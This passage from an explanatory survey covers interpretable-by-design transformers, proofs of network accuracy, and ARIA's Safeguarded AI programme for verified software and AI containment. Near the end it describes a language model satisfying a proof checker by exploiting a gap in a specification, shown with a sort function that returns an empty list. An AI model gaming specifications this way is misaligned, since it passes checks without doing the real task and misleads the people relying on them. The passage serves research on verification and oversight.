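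Friedman and colleagues therefore constrained a transformer so that it always has an equivalent program. Each attention head reads three variables. A learned table maps the value of the first to a value to look for in the second, and the head copies the third from the closest match. It stores the result as a new variable without overwriting old ones. Training adjusts the probabilities of the possible choices of variables and table entries, and gradually makes these choices discrete. At the end, the most probable choices become a Python program that behaves identically to the network.

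In one toy task, letters and numbers alternate, and the program has to find the number that followed an earlier occurrence of the final letter. For `a1b2b2a`, the answer is 1. The learned program made no mistakes on held-out data and amounts to two steps:

```
previous = the token just before each position
answer   = the closest token whose "previous" is the final letter
```

The table shows the best results on seven harder tasks, with inputs of at most 16 tokens for the bracket tasks and eight for the others.

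| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count how often each letter occurs | 100% |
| Sort the letters | 99.83% |
| Reverse the string | 99.79% |
| Check one kind of bracket | 99.30% |
| Check two kinds of bracket | 99.09% |
| Count how many different letters are equally common | 98.40% |
| List the letters from most to least common | 75.69% |

With longer inputs and larger vocabularies, accuracy fell more steeply than for ordinary transformers, and the gap exceeded 50% in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blame training, because they could write a perfect program of this kind by hand for many tasks. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that research on ALTA, a later compiler that supports loops, also examined solutions that a transformer can express but training doesn't find.

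The learned programs can also be hard to understand. One sorting program with an accuracy above 99% was about 300 lines long, even without its final layer of weights. A hand-written RASP solution needs only two layers with one attention head, but the learned program relies on a collection of rules of thumb. For instance, one function looks for a 1 when filling the first places of the output and for a 4 when filling later ones. Each function is easy to read, but readers would find it hard to tell from all 300 lines which inputs the program will sort wrongly.

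Friedman and colleagues also trained a program on real text, using about 14,000 sentences, to label the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its labels that are right with the share of names it finds, was 76.1. A small standard transformer scored 70.5, so the constraints did not hurt performance on this task. Giving each word its most common label scored 66.2. But the program's inputs are numbered groups of words formed during training, and readers have to work out what each group means before the code's conditions make sense. One group contains "Australia", "France" and "Spain", while another contains "German", "television" and "newspaper".

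### Predicting which tasks extend to longer inputs

RASP has also helped researchers predict how ordinary transformers behave, without extracting a program from them. A restricted version, C-RASP, can count the positions that meet a condition and compare the counts. That is enough to check whether brackets balance:

```
opens(i)  = number of "(" up to position i
closes(i) = number of ")" up to position i
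bad(i)    = closes(i) > opens(i)
valid     = opens equals closes at the end, and bad is never true
```

Some tasks that look simpler have no C-RASP program. One is to decide, for a string of the letters a, b and e, whether the last letter other than e is a b. The answer is yes for `aeebee` and no for `beeaee`, although the two strings have the same letter counts. A recurrent network needs only one bit of memory for this task, but transformers struggle to do it perfectly on long inputs.

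*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) proves that, under an idealised model of learning, transformers generalise to longer inputs on any task with a C-RASP program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) explains that this idealisation involves a series of transformers that are trained on longer and longer inputs and eventually settle on one algorithm. The theorem therefore doesn't give a training length that is long enough in practice.

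Experiments mostly agree with the theory. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) trained transformers on strings of up to 200 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 500. Accuracy stayed high for tasks with a C-RASP program and consistently fell for those without one, regardless of the random starting weights. This supports the earlier explanation that a model extrapolates well when its building blocks suit the task.

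*Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) applies the theory to copying and retrieval, which language models do constantly. The guarantee covers finding a word that occurs once and returning the word next to it. If the word occurs several times, as most words in a long document do, whether the guarantee holds depends on the exact version of the task. Any such prediction requires defining the task precisely enough to ask whether a program for it exists, which is possible for retrieval but not for summarising.

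### Networks with few connections

Transformer Programs restrict what each part of a network can compute. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) instead restricts the number of connections. The OpenAI team trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They started with a full network and gradually kept fewer weights. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

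They tested the models on 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm looked for the smallest circuit that could still perform it while the rest of the network was fixed at its average activity. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those from an ordinary network that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on its task. This check matters because the retrained model in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* could do its task without the programs that were supposed to explain it.

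The circuit for closing strings has nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones, and an attention head copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Suppose each open bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. After `[[1,2` the average is 2/5, or 0.4, and after `[1,2` it is 1/4, or 0.25, so a threshold of 0.3 separates them. But 40 tokens into a nested list, the average can be as low as 2/40, or 0.05, and the circuit will classify the list as flat.

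Gao and colleagues confirmed that the full model fails on long nested lists. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched open brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Here, understanding the network let people predict where it would go wrong, whereas the apartment-price formula did not let its readers do this.

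However, Gao and colleagues interpreted three circuits by hand, which they chose because they seemed simple, and each took a researcher about a day. Some concepts were still spread across several neurons, especially in harder tasks. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues think sparse models will probably never match the most capable models, and they had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

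The method might still help explain an existing network. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal states. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change to the ordinary model, that model became much more likely to output a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect.

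A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, far more than in ordinary models. Sparsity makes single weights easier to interpret, but their number may still be a problem, as it is with labelled neurons.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

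An interpretation can sound convincing and still leave out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tests interpretations by using them to prove that a network reaches some minimum accuracy. A good interpretation should shorten the proof without greatly lowering the accuracy it guarantees.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The task has 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% across the 151 networks.

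The networks work by paying far more attention to larger numbers and copying what they attend to. On average, a number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the list 5, 9, 8, 3, this gives:

```
relative attention:  9: 1    8: 0.29    5: 0.007    3: 0.0006
share of the total:  9: 77%  8: 22%     5 and 3 together: under 1%
```

This structure reduces the number of cases to check. For each list, Gross and colleagues consider simpler lists that contain at most three different numbers and have the same largest and last numbers as the original. They prove that if the network is right on all these simpler lists, it is right on the original. They also assume the worst possible order of the numbers, which avoids checking each order separately.

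Other proofs simplify the network's calculations further. The table shows the approximate number of arithmetic operations for some of the 102 proof strategies and the average accuracy they guarantee.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Avoid checking every combination of three numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
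| The same, without separating averages from small variations | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Simplify a minor component, with a crude limit on the error | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The later proofs reduce the number of operations by only another factor of 16 and give much weaker guarantees, although the networks are just as accurate as before.

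The guarantees weaken because an interpretation describes only the main pattern in the weights, and the rest looks like noise. The calculation that determines where the model attends multiplies several matrices together. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the error limit was orders of magnitude too large and the proof guaranteed nothing useful. This happened even though the main pattern in the calculation is about 620 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the others should hardly matter.

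Unrelated errors mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they build up, unless it can rule that case out. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short explanation for why the errors don't build up. This is a serious obstacle for language models, which have many more layers than these test networks.

They extended the experiments to another 604 models with lists of other lengths, but still with one layer and no feed-forward networks. For future work, they suggest estimating typical errors instead of worst-case ones, which could scale better but would no longer give a strict guarantee.

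### Moving knowledge into provable code

If proofs about networks are hard to shorten, it may be better to move what a network has learned into ordinary code and prove that the code meets a safety specification. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued for this approach in 2023. They said people shouldn't have to trust a powerful system they cannot inspect, because automated tools could do both steps. MIPS, which extracts short programs from recurrent networks, is a small example of the first step.

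In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues set out a more general framework, which requires a mathematical model of the world, a specification and a verifier that checks a proof that the system meets the specification in that model. ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, adopted this approach in its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led at first. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes the programme's "proof certificates" as arguments that a computer can check efficiently, even if they were hard to find.

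Critics doubt that people can write the specification. *Science of Safe AI* points out that how harmful an action is depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory is less of a problem than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance. A rule against spills treats the two alike, and a rule against "harm" is too vague for anyone to prove that a system obeys it. The model of the world can also be incomplete, which limits the guarantees of verified shields as well.

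*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the programme's thesis, accepts that large-scale proofs would shift the need for trust onto specifications and assumptions. Its proposed remedies include software that shows people edge cases and hidden assumptions, and monitors that check whether a running system's observations still fit the model. A specification could also limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing, instead of forbidding harm altogether.

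Most of these remedies are still research aims. People often approved faulty specifications in the temporal logic experiment, which suggests that specifications will be difficult to review. A monitor can detect that the model no longer fits, but the backup controller then has to act safely in a situation the model may not describe.

ARIA later cancelled the programme's competition for a team to develop specialised AI for writing proofs. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving so quickly that many of the necessary abilities would probably arrive anyway. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and proof. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that countries had become less likely to agree to release powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers", one of the programme's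 original aims.

The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a total budget of £59 million, including £22 million for eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. The programme has dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, but the existing ones are continuing. Software is easier to start with because its designers can often state exactly what a component should do, and a proof needs fewer assumptions about the physical world.

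### Checking only what the model writes

When a language model writes software, the model can remain a black box. It writes a program together with a proof, and a small trusted program, the kernel, checks every step of the proof. The result doesn't depend on how the model found the program or whether the model is reliable. FunSearch works similarly but uses a score instead of a proof. *Spec2Weights* also takes this approach: a language model writes a neural network, and only the network needs a certificate.

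This arrangement makes use of what language models are good at, because finding a proof can be very hard while checking it is routine. Dalrymple argues that a kernel is also much harder to cheat than a set of tests, since the proof has to cover every case. But the model can still exploit a gap in the specification. Suppose the specification for a sorting function says only that the output must be in order. This function meets it on every input:

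```
def sort(items):
    return []
```

The missing requirement is that the output contains exactly the same items as the input. An omission like this is harder to notice in a larger piece of software.

There is good evidence that verified software can resist attack. According to Ammann, components from HACMS, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, withstood repeated attacks by security experts on the systems that used them, including a crewed helicopter. But proofs have taken much more effort as systems grew, and ARIA's new projects aim to find out whether AI can change that.

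A chatbot's answer or a translation is not a program, so this approach cannot prove it correct. But it can still verify software around a model that limits what the model may do, as a verified shield does for a neural controller. Containing AI agents is one aim of ARIA's new projects. A proof about the container could guarantee that an agent never opens certain files, provided that the hardware works as assumed, but not that its advice about the permitted files is good.
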